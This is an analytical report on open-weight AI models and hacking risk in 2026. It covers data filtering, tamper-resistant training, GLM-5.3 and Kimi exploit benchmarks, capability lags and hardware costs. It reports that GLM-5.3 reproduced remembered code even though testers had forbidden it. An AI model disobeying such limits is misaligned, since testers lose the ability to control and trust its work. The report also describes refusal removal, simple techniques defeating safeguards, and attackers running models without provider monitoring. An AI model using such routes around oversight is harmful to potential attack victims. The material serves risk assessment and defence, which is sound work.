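Zhang proposes that developers state exactly which attacker a test represents, including the attacker's skill, prior knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. This would make results easier to compare. Wallace and colleagues are fairly explicit about skill, data and money. Time is much harder to specify for files that remain in circulation.

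### Filtering the training data

Some developers filter the pretraining data to keep a model from learning certain material. If the model never learns it, an attacker cannot recover it by removing refusals, and would have to find the material and teach it to the model.

OpenAI filtered gpt-oss for hazardous knowledge about biological weapons and also cut several general biology datasets roughly in half. To test the effect of this cut, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. The two models were about equally good at mathematics and general science, and gpt-oss was no worse at biology, which suggests that halving the data had little effect. The researchers found this encouraging because it implied that an attacker might gain little from simply training gpt-oss on more biology. However, the comparison was not a controlled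 experiment, because the models differed in other ways.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues ran such an experiment in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents related to biological threats. Filtering out those documents took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also withstood attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 training steps on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Earlier defences, added after pretraining, had failed at least ten times sooner.

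The filter also discarded many harmless documents, and the filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt. Anyone who runs a model locally can connect it to a search engine or a folder of papers, and the browser contributed much of the gain in OpenAI's biology tests. Filtering therefore protects most when the dangerous information is hard to find elsewhere.

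The two results are fairly easy to reconcile, because halving a dataset still leaves the model plenty of text about most facts in it, while O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove a whole subject. Reviewing this and other research, Casper and colleagues find that filters seem to give lasting protection when they cover an entire scientific or engineering field, but not when they target a narrow scientific topic or a tendency such as toxic language.

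Whether the method would protect a frontier model is less clear. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were about one-seventeenth the size of gpt-oss-120b and one four-hundredth the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. A filter also has to recognise dangerous material in many languages and judge it in context. If it fails, the developer may find out only at the end of a long training run and have to start again.

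### Moonshot's attempt to make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3, the company's previous model, with much more post-training across hundreds of fields. The post reports that the new model scored 65.7% on a test of programming agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. People could use the model only through Moonshot's own services until November 4, when the company published its 2.8 trillion weights under a Moonshot licence.

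*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises what Moonshot's announcement says about hacking. The model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training grew. Moonshot traced this to security material in the mid-training data (used between pretraining and post-training) and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

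The company then measured the effect and published the results, which developers rarely do. Its test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The model receives the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to take control of the program. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3%. Moonshot also tested DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which solved 85.7% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

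On these figures, post-training with the security material raised the score by 57 points, and removing that material lowered it by about 10, leaving the released model with about five-sixths of the gain.

Even the 10-point difference is uncertain. All four scores match a test of 21 tasks, with 19, 17, 18 and 7 solved, although a multiple of 21 would fit as well. If there were 21 tasks, the two versions of K3.1 Pro differed by two tasks, which could easily be chance. The improvement over Kimi K3, from 7 tasks to 17, is too large to dismiss as chance. Moonshot's figures are therefore good evidence that K3.1 Pro is much better at hacking than Kimi K3, but weak evidence that the filtering helped.

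The filtering also began late. K3.1 Pro started from Kimi K3, so removing material from later training could not undo what K3 had learned in its own pretraining. The score of 81% is for the model as Moonshot released it, but an attacker could train it further on security tasks and might recover some or all of the difference. Moonshot would need to run the kind of test that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss to find out how much.

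Moonshot does not want its open models to be better at hacking than every model before them, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). Moonshot says K3.1 Pro meets this standard because it is weaker than closed models that have been public for at least three months. But those closed models run behind their providers' filters and monitoring, so an open model that matches their ability without those controls gives attackers something new. The standard also sets no fixed limit, since it allows an open model to be as dangerous as closed models were a few months earlier.

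The comparison with V4.1-Flash is more relevant to marginal risk. K3.1 Pro would have been the best open model on Moonshot's test with the security material, but without it K3.1 Pro came second to V4.1-Flash, which attackers could already use. That is a small but real reason to prefer the filtered version.

Outsiders can now test the released weights, but they can't repeat the comparison because Moonshot has not published the version trained with the security material. Maier suggests asking other developers, of both open and closed models, to report the same before-and-after figures. These figures would be more useful if developers also reported the number of tasks and a result after hostile fine-tuning.

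### Why hacking is harder to filter out than biology

Filtering removes the data behind a dangerous ability from the training set and keeps the data behind useful ones. Much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon consists of particular facts and laboratory techniques that appear mainly in specialised texts. A model not trained on those texts cannot easily infer the missing knowledge from chemistry textbooks and novels. It can still write essays, program and translate, because those abilities depend on other data.

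An attack on software relies much more on general skills. The model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what the program will do with unexpected input, write code, run it and learn from the errors. A programmer does all of this to fix an ordinary bug. A developer can filter articles about known attacks out of the training data, but removing everything that teaches these skills would leave a model that cannot program, and few people would want to download it.

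Both companies' experiments support this. OpenAI trained gpt-oss specifically on hacking, but the model barely improved because its general skills as an agent were poor. Moonshot removed training specifically about hacking, and its model lost little hacking ability, probably because that ability now came mostly from its general skills. If this explanation is right, open models will keep getting better at hacking as they get better at programming, even if developers don't deliberately teach it. The evidence is limited to two models and a few tests, and Casper and colleagues still treat it as an open question whether filtering works for abilities so entangled with general skills.

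Defenders also need the knowledge that a filter removes. An engineer has to recognise a flaw to repair it, and often writes a small attack to prove that the repair works. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations secure old software that rarely gets a security review. A model that knew less about attacks would be less useful for this. Biology has a milder version of this problem, since vaccine researchers study dangerous viruses. But they are a small group, and a provider could identify them and give them a hosted model with the missing knowledge, whereas almost everyone who writes software needs some security skills.

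### Tamper-resistant training in 2026

Tamper-resistant training takes a different approach. The developer accepts that people will fine-tune the model and tries to make harmful fine-tuning fail. One method, which Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2024, simulates attacks during training. If A(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned the original weights θ, the developer looks for weights that keep

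L(θ) + λ · H(A(θ))

as small as possible. Here L measures the model's errors on ordinary tasks, H measures its harmful ability after the attack, and λ sets how much the developer cares about the second compared with the first. A high λ gives more protection but may make the model less useful.

The weakness is in A, because the developer can simulate only some attacks and a real attacker can choose another. Later in 2024, Qi and colleagues re-examined this method and a similar one, and found that small changes to the fine-tuning procedure could be enough to defeat them. They also warned that a defence can easily look more durable than it is, because its inventors tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind. Unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge a model has already acquired, has had similar trouble, and Casper and colleagues report that such knowledge is difficult to remove.

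By 2026 the aim had become more modest. Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make harmful changes sufficiently laborious. That would still be useful, because a defence that raised the cost of an attack from a few hundred dollars to a few million would stop most criminals, though not a government. But it would have to withstand every attacker, because a single successful one can publish the altered weights, as people have already done with abliterated copies of gpt-oss. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that current methods either weaken useful abilities or fail under attack, but think it is too early to give up on them.

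Neither OpenAI nor Moonshot based its decision to publish on tamper resistance. Wallace and colleagues write that future releases will probably need it, since even small open models may eventually reach the High level. In July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab, an American company that published two open-weight models that summer, still described separating dangerous abilities from general intelligence as a research question. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) proposes testing each model, releasing it in stages and choosing the most open option that the evidence supports. If a model has a dangerous ability that its developer cannot remove, that option may be to keep the model hosted.

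## GLM-5.3: an open model close to the frontier in hacking

On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the successor to the model it had published while Fable 5 was offline. The company warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, and then it published them. CAISI, the security company Irregular and the research group Epoch AI all rated GLM-5.3 the best open-weight model at hacking so far. Estimates placed it about four to seven months behind the best closed models. Nobody could monitor what attackers did with it.

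### Two weeks between announcement and publication

Z.ai started from the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of the improvement came from post-training. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company writes that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Axios reports that Z.ai let the model practise security tasks to get better at finding flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai had not intended the model to improve so much at turning flaws into working attacks. Z.ai's own scores fit that account. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws in source code, GLM-5.2 scored 77.2% and GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can produce working attacks, the score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%.

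Z.ai sold access to the hosted model from the start, through its coding subscriptions and API. KrASIA reports that Z.ai limited the most sensitive security functions to selected partners and verified users, in a "trusted access" programme. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying open weights. While the main model's weights were still unavailable, Z.ai published those of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion weights.

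Z.ai described three layers of protection: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Vetting partners no longer served a purpose once anyone could download the model, and of the three layers, only the refusal training is built into the weights. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people who have the weights can often reverse such training easily. Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the published model. The model's download page has since shown 410,074 downloads in a month, 37 quantised versions and three fine-tuned ones.

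The delay could still do some lasting good, because any software flaw that partners found using GLM-5.3 and maintainers fixed would stay fixed whatever happened to the weights. But two weeks is a short time to find flaws, write fixes and persuade people to install them. Anthropic had given defenders a longer head start in April, when it offered Claude Mythos Preview, its first model able to build complete attacks on its own, only to trusted organisations. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

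### Attacks on a browser engine

Most of the figures on GLM-5.3 come from ExploitBench, a benchmark from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains the procedure. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs the flaw, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. Software then runs the attack and checks it for 16 abilities. The easiest include reaching the faulty code and making V8 crash. Reading and writing the program's memory at will is harder, and the most serious is arbitrary code execution, making V8 run any code the attacker chooses.

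Japan's AI Safety Institute gave GLM-5.3 one attempt at each flaw, with up to 300 rounds of interaction. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 at first averaged only 0.61 points out of 16, while the older GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80. The institute read the logs and found that in 32 of the 41 tasks GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything to the grading tool. It changed three settings that controlled whether the model saw its own earlier reasoning and whether its reasoning mode was explicitly on, then retested both models. GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 and GLM-5.2 averaged 3.37.

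In the second test, GLM-5.3 reached the top level of severity in eight tasks, and in seven of those it achieved arbitrary code execution. GLM-5.2 reached the top level in none and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. Running all 41 tasks cost about $679 at Z.ai's prices and took 74 hours. If the institute had stopped after the first test, it would have reported that the new model was nearly harmless. Attackers also have good reason to look for better settings, and the institute warns that failing to find an ability in an open-weight model does not show that the model lacks it.

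Other testers got similar results. Z.ai's own figure corresponds to about 8.7 points out of 16. In its September 17 assessment, CAISI got about 9.8, but it gave the model three attempts at each task and counted the best.

Anthropic published its results on September 29. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 built a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), compared with 56 of 410 (14%) for Mythos Preview. The difference could easily be chance. The total of 410 suggests ten attempts at each of the 41 flaws. If so, the results depend heavily on a few flaws that the models could exploit repeatedly, and the comparison is less precise than one based on 410 independent attempts.

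Mythos Preview was by then an old model. In Z.ai's own comparison, the best closed models scored 78% and 76.5% on ExploitBench, against 54.4% for GLM-5.3. They were further ahead on ExploitGym, a larger set of 869 tasks. With six hours per task, GLM-5.3 solved 130, and the two best closed models solved 247 and 293. GLM-5.3 came first only on CyberGym, with 84.5% against 83.8% and 83.6%. Z.ai ran that test once on 1,507 tasks, so the lead is about ten tasks and is best read as a tie. GLM-5.3 had therefore caught up with the newest closed models in finding known flaws but not in exploiting them.

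ExploitBench is also easier than a real attack in some respects. The benchmark gives the model the flaw's location at the start. V8 runs by itself, without the barriers that Chrome puts between a compromised web page and the rest of the computer. The flaws are public, so the training data may have included discussions of them or finished attacks. Japan's institute could not tell whether GLM-5.3 had worked out its attacks or partly reproduced them from its training data.

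### Longer attacks and remembered code

Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out a whole attack, not just individual steps, using 13 scenarios based partly on real incidents. The model had to choose a route through a simulated network, complete steps that depended on one another, and recover from failures. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model completed three of the scenarios at least once. In those three, it used an initial foothold to reach internal services, opened new connections through the network and coordinated work on several machines. It also wrote and repaired its own tools for extracting data.

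This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but closed models did far better. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate, non-identical assessment.

In July, British and American testers had tried an earlier open model, Kimi K3, on a similar exercise called "The Last Ones". It simulates a company network of about 20 machines, and the full attack has 32 steps that would take a human expert around 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 had averaged step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, while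 the best closed models did so in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests, based on Kimi K3's result, that the alarm about open models may exceed the threat. That was a fair reading in July, but Kimi K3's result is poor evidence about GLM-5.3, which came out a month later and achieved arbitrary code execution seven times in the Japanese test. Kimi K3's single success on the network also deserves some weight, because an attacker can run a model ten times and needs only one success. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if given initial access. They add that the exercise had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

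Irregular also found a problem with tests of whether a model can discover flaws. It had inserted flaws into open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which sometimes gave it an early clue. Comparing a program with its remembered original can reveal an inserted flaw but not a real undiscovered one, which is in the original too, so scores on such tests may overstate how many new flaws a model would find. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even though Irregular had forbidden it. Closed models had also relied on remembered code.

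### Safeguards and Anthropic's commercial interest

GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios. Earlier open models had done little better. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten ExploitBench tasks. This is probably because an ExploitBench task states no criminal aim, and a security engineer might ask for the same thing.

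Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic report that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They say the release has no "meaningful safeguards" and conclude that it significantly increases what malicious actors can do. The percentages matter less than they would for a hosted model because people can remove refusals from the weights, so weak refusals mainly help those who could not or would not do that.

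Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion because it sells closed models, Z.ai offers a much cheaper alternative, and Washington was considering restrictions on open models when the warning appeared. OpenAI had similar interests. In August, weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, its president, Greg Brockman, linked to GLM-5.3's launch page and warned that open models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

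However, other sources support much of Anthropic's case. CAISI also found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking, and put it about four months behind leading American models. This agrees closely with Anthropic's assessment, since Mythos Preview came out four months before GLM-5.3 was announced. CAISI's ExploitBench scores for the two models were similar, at 57% for Mythos Preview in July and about 61% for GLM-5.3 in September, though CAISI may have counted attempts differently each time. CAISI may be biased too, because it is part of a department that promotes American AI. Japan's institute has no commercial interest in American models, and it scored GLM-5.3 well above Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai's own figures also show a large improvement.

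Anthropic is the only source for the rates at which simple techniques defeated the safeguards, and for the judgement that the added danger is "significant". Z.ai's comparison gives some support to that judgement, because GLM-5.3 scored higher on ExploitBench than Kimi K3 (32.2%), which attackers could already use.

### Measuring how far behind open models are

If an open model with ability a comes out on date s, and a closed model first reached that ability on date t, the capability lag is s − t. The dates are easy to find, but testers can't observe ability directly, so they have to infer it from performance on tasks.

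CAISI uses a method based on item response theory, which educational testers developed for comparing students who have sat different exams. In its simplest form, each model has an ability a and each task a difficulty d, and

odds of solving the task = 10^((a − d)/400).

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. A model 400 points stronger has odds of ten to one, so it would solve about 91% of such tasks. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best explain all the results. CAISI then draws a line through the abilities of the best American models over time and checks when that line passed the open model's ability.

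The UK's AISI makes more direct comparisons. It gave GLM-5.2 five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws. The model did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On simulated networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute combines these two results into a published lag of four to seven months. For open models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a lag of six to ten months.

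| Estimate | Open-weight model | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK's AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| UK's AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | CAISI's hacking assessment | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | Index of general ability | 4 months on average |
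| Sebastian Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General benchmarks | About 3 months |

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* is the source of Epoch AI's hacking estimate, and a separate Epoch AI analysis is the source of the general one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* contains the calculation that Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, made in December 2026. Another study estimates how long a human expert would need for each task and measures how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. That study's result for the older GLM-5 is 5.7 months, according to an issue of the newsletter Import AI reposted by 4o4-ai.

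The estimates disagree partly because they cover different models and abilities. Chinese developers have concentrated on programming and general office work, so a shorter lag there than in hacking is unsurprising. Within hacking, open models do better on short tasks than on long ones. The UK's institute cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck on the institute's test networks because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not keep to a long plan. The institute treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

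The estimated lag also depends on which dates are compared. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but published the weights two weeks later. Mythos Preview existed in April, but most people could not use it. Some testers also try harder than others to get the best out of an open model. The UK's institute says that its set-up probably underestimates open models slightly. Japan's first test underestimated GLM-5.3 enormously, so a lag calculated from it would have been far too long.

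A four-month lag would put open models in August level with the leading models of April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the UK's institute had ever seen. A lag of six or seven months would put them level with the leading models of January or February, before those jumps. The two estimates therefore differ on whether an open model had made the same jump by August. Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview suggests that it had, at least in building attacks on V8. Irregular's result, three scenarios out of 13, suggests that it may not have done so for whole operations.

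A lag in months also doesn't measure how much weaker the open model is. If closed models are gaining 25 points a month on CAISI's scale, an open model four months behind is 100 points weaker, and the best closed model's odds of success on any given task are 1.8 times as high. If they are gaining 100 points a month, the same lag is a 400-point gap, and the odds are ten times as high. When closed models improve faster, their lead in ability can grow while the lag in months stays the same or shrinks.

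For defenders, however, the lag in months matters most. The UK's institute describes it as preparation time for people with access to the best closed models to repair systems before anyone can use similar abilities without safeguards. Only those with access can use that time, and Anthropic chose who got Mythos Preview. A hospital outside the programme benefits only if someone else finds the flaws in its software and the hospital installs the repairs.

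### What defenders have done with open models

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a benefit to defenders, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield". It reported that its models had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some about 40 years old. The flaws were in operating systems, browser engines and network software. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists Tsinghua and Nankai universities and the security companies Qi An Xin and Venustech among the partners in this work. Accounts differ on how serious the flaws were. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) describes 1,097 of them as medium to high severity, while Axios counts more than 1,000 as high or critical.

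Large vulnerability counts need some caution. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites the paper that introduced CyberGym. Its researchers produced 759 crashes in real programs, checked them by hand, and confirmed nine previously unknown flaws. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* describes the vulnerabilities in Z.ai's total as verified, so that ratio of crashes to confirmed flaws does not apply to them. But finding a flaw protects nobody until the maintainers repair it, and the total does not show how many they have repaired. Many open-source projects have one or two unpaid maintainers, who may struggle to handle hundreds of reports.

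Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code with GLM-5.3, and invited open-source maintainers to have their projects checked. These services run on Z.ai's servers, so the company could have offered them without publishing the weights. Published weights are most useful to organisations that will not send secret code to an outside company, or that need a model that does not refuse requests. Hugging Face needed such a model in July, and the Chinese model its staff used to investigate OpenAI's break-in was GLM-5.2.

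The UK's institute estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. At these prices, a small software company can afford to check its code, and a criminal can afford to try many targets.

Japan's institute suggests that defenders could also test open models to learn what attackers can do. Most organisations have more known flaws than they have time to repair, so they start with those that look most severe or that attackers are already exploiting. The institute proposes that they also consider whether a downloadable model can exploit a flaw. They would confirm from the logs which flaw the model used, check whether they run the affected version and whether outsiders can reach it, and then decide how urgent the repair is. The institute has not yet tested whether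 this helps organisations choose which flaws to repair first.

### What a lack of attributed attacks can show

Security researchers had been warning about open models since June, when Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported fears that GLM-5.2 would make advanced hacking much cheaper. On October 6, a little over a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights and a week after Anthropic's warning, Nathan Lambert argued in his Interconnects essay *The cyber risk discourse is broken* that the predicted harm had not appeared. According to Blanco's summary of the essay's main point, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, and Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

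The lack of publicly attributed attacks weakens the case more if investigators would usually trace such attacks to the model. Suppose attackers carry out N serious attacks with GLM-5.3, and investigators publicly link each one to the model with probability r. If the cases are independent, the chance that none has been publicly linked to it is (1 − r)^N. If r is 50%, that chance is only 3% after five attacks, so the lack of attributions would be strong evidence that there had been fewer. If r is 5%, the chance is still 36% after 20 attacks.

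The true value of r is unknown but probably low. When a criminal runs GLM-5.3 on a private machine, no provider has records like those behind Anthropic's September misuse report. Victims can seldom tell from working exploit code which model wrote it, or whether a model did. Investigators might find out from a seized computer, files the attackers left behind, or a company that hosted the model for them, but this often takes months, and Lambert was writing after little more than a month.

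The lack of reported harm is stronger evidence about some harms than others. If GLM-5.3 had let criminals shut down dozens of hospitals, people would have noticed the shutdowns even without knowing which model was responsible. So Lambert's observation is evidence against the most alarming forecasts, in which the release would quickly lead to obvious disasters. It is much weaker evidence against quiet theft of data, or against criminals doing what they did before at lower cost. A better measure of those harms would be whether, once strong open models were available, attacks of all kinds became more frequent or followed more quickly after a flaw became public. Even then, closed models and ordinary criminal tools could also explain the change.

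Some evidence shows that attackers have misused open AI tools. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. That was before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, and an open-source agent can also run on a closed model, so the case does not show what an open-weight model contributed. Japan's institute cites a more directly relevant report of attackers who installed an open-weight model in a cloud account they had hijacked. They got computing power at the victim's expense and used the model without a provider watching. Neither AsiaOne's report of October 29 nor 日本時事新聞's of November 9 names a real attack carried out with GLM-5.3.

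Exploit tests may also miss the main effect on crime. Saxe argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, which includes brokers who sell access to hacked networks and people who move the money. A private model could help with many of these jobs. For example, one person might supervise several agents as they break into networks and spread through them. On this view, GLM-5.2 was already good enough to matter, and the improvement from 24% to 54% on ExploitBench understates some dangers and overstates others.

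A writer in Lawfare concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should instead prepare for everybody to have a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, mainly by improving the security of public and private systems. GLM-5.3 falls short of that, since it is weaker than Mythos 5 at building attacks and its 753 billion weights do not fit on an ordinary desktop. Unlike any control on a model, repairing a flaw stops attackers from using it whatever model they have and wherever they got it. But the repair has to reach every organisation that runs the faulty software, and four to seven months is not long for those that depend on old systems or have nobody to install it.

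## Kimi K3: the hardware and hosts that large open models still need

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and at first offered it only as a hosted model. The company's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* called it the first open model of its size, with 2.8 trillion weights, and promised to publish them by July 27. They appeared that day as a 1.56-terabyte download. 凤凰网's *月之暗面全面开源Kimi K3，30分钟登顶开源社区趋势榜* (2026) said anyone could now download and deploy the model. A day later, *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* (张, 2026) put the minimum cost of entry at 2 million, presumably yuan (roughly $300,000).

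Anyone with a big enough disk can keep a copy of K3, but very few people own a machine that runs it at a useful speed. Everyone else has to rent servers or pay a host to run it, so other companies hold some of the control that Moonshot gave up.

### How much memory a model needs

A model runs at full speed only if all its weights fit in the fast memory attached to the AI chips. The memory they take up is

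gigabytes = weights in billions × bits per weight ÷ 8,

since a byte has eight bits. Many developers publish models at 16 bits per weight, and users often shrink them to four.

A current server makes a useful yardstick. The DGX B300 from NVIDIA has eight chips with 288 gigabytes each, about 2,300 in all. (Its NVIDIA product page gives 2,100, which would raise the percentages below by about a tenth.)

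| Model | Weights | Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | Share of the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small laptop model | 7 billion | 16 | 14 GB | 0.6% |
| Small laptop model | 7 billion | 4 | 3.5 GB | 0.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 16 | 1,488 GB | 65% |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 4 | 372 GB | 16% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 billion | 4 | 1,400 GB | 61% |

The published files are slightly larger than these results. *Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.2* (van Weelie, 2026) gives the figure of 744 billion weights for GLM-5.2, but Willison counts 753 billion, which fits the 1.51-terabyte download better. K3's file is 1.56 terabytes because, as Runpod explains, Moonshot stored only part of the model at four bits and the rest at 16, for an average of about 4.5 bits per weight. The published K3 therefore takes up only slightly more space than the published GLM-5.2, although it has almost four times as many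 weights. Moonshot trained K3 to work at four bits and published no 16-bit version.

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its weights belong to separate blocks called experts. It uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. Dell's *Kimi K3*, a copy of Moonshot's description of the model, puts the number of weights in use at any moment at 104 billion, about 4% of the total. Using so few weights greatly reduces the arithmetic but not the memory the model needs, because the next token may require different experts.

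### What the formula leaves out

The machine also needs memory for the conversation. In an ordinary language model, this working memory (the KV cache) grows with every token, and each user needs a separate one. Moonshot reduced the problem in K3 by giving 69 of its 93 layers a fixed-size memory, but the memory for the other 24 still grows with the text. An agent that has read a large program can easily use hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a host may serve many such agents at once.

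vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of a widely used open-source program for running models, reports that K3 "can barely fit" in one DGX B300. Runpod got it working on such a server with up to 128,000 tokens of text at a time, an eighth of what the model can handle. On NVIDIA's B200 chips, vLLM puts the minimum at 16. According to SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a guide to a rival program, a user needs 32 of the older H100s, but only eight of AMD's MI355X chips.

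These are the minimums for getting any answer. vLLM's *Kimi K3* recommends several servers for real traffic, and Hyperstack reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more closely linked chips for efficient service. Training the model further would take much more memory than running it, because the software must store corrections and intermediate results as well as the weights.

The formula also doesn't account for speed. An owner could keep most of K3 on a disk and load the experts as needed. At four bits, the 104 billion weights needed for each token take up 52 gigabytes, and a fast solid-state drive reads about seven gigabytes a second. Each token would take several seconds, and an answer of 1,000 tokens would take an hour or two. That might be acceptable for one important question, but an agent that writes millions of tokens would take months.

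### What "local" means at each size

A 7-billion-weight model is local in the everyday sense. It fits on a laptop and works without a network.

An organisation with a machine room can run GLM-5.2 locally. A determined hobbyist could also run it at home, because with its weights stored at four bits each it would fit on the largest desktop computers (Apple has sold one with 512 gigabytes of memory). It would run more slowly there and might lose some quality.

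Running K3 locally means running it in a data centre. A DGX B300 server weighs about as much as two adults and draws 14.5 kilowatts, so it uses roughly as much electricity in a day as a dozen American homes. A bank or a government can buy one, but almost everyone else who wants a private copy will rent the hardware, which still counts as local operation.

Renting the hardware to run K3 is easy. On July 28, the day after the release, the cloud company Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 of its own H100 GPUs, and the model was answering requests 11 minutes after the software started. Hyperstack rents out those 32 GPUs for a total of $64 an hour, which is about $1,500 a day or $560,000 a year.

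Most users have no reason to pay even that. vLLM measured K3 at 118 tokens a second for a single user, or about 425,000 tokens an hour, on newer chips than Hyperstack's and without an optional speed-up. Most hosts charged $15 per million output tokens on the day of the release (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), so an hour's output would have cost about $6.40, plus a charge for input. Hosts can charge so little because they share each machine among many customers. Someone who wants to use K3 alone and unobserved would pay about ten times as much.

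### Cloud companies and customer checks

A cloud company knows who is paying, which chips they have rented and for how long. It might also notice a 1.56-terabyte download from Hugging Face. It doesn't normally look at what the customer's programs are doing. If it has grounds for suspicion, it can close the account.

K3's size makes this control somewhat stronger. The chips running it have to exchange data constantly over fast connections, so a customer can't easily hide the job by renting a few chips from each of ten companies. A cloud company could check the identity of anyone who rents enough linked memory for a model of that size. This check would also apply to universities, film studios and drug companies, but not to anyone running a smaller model.

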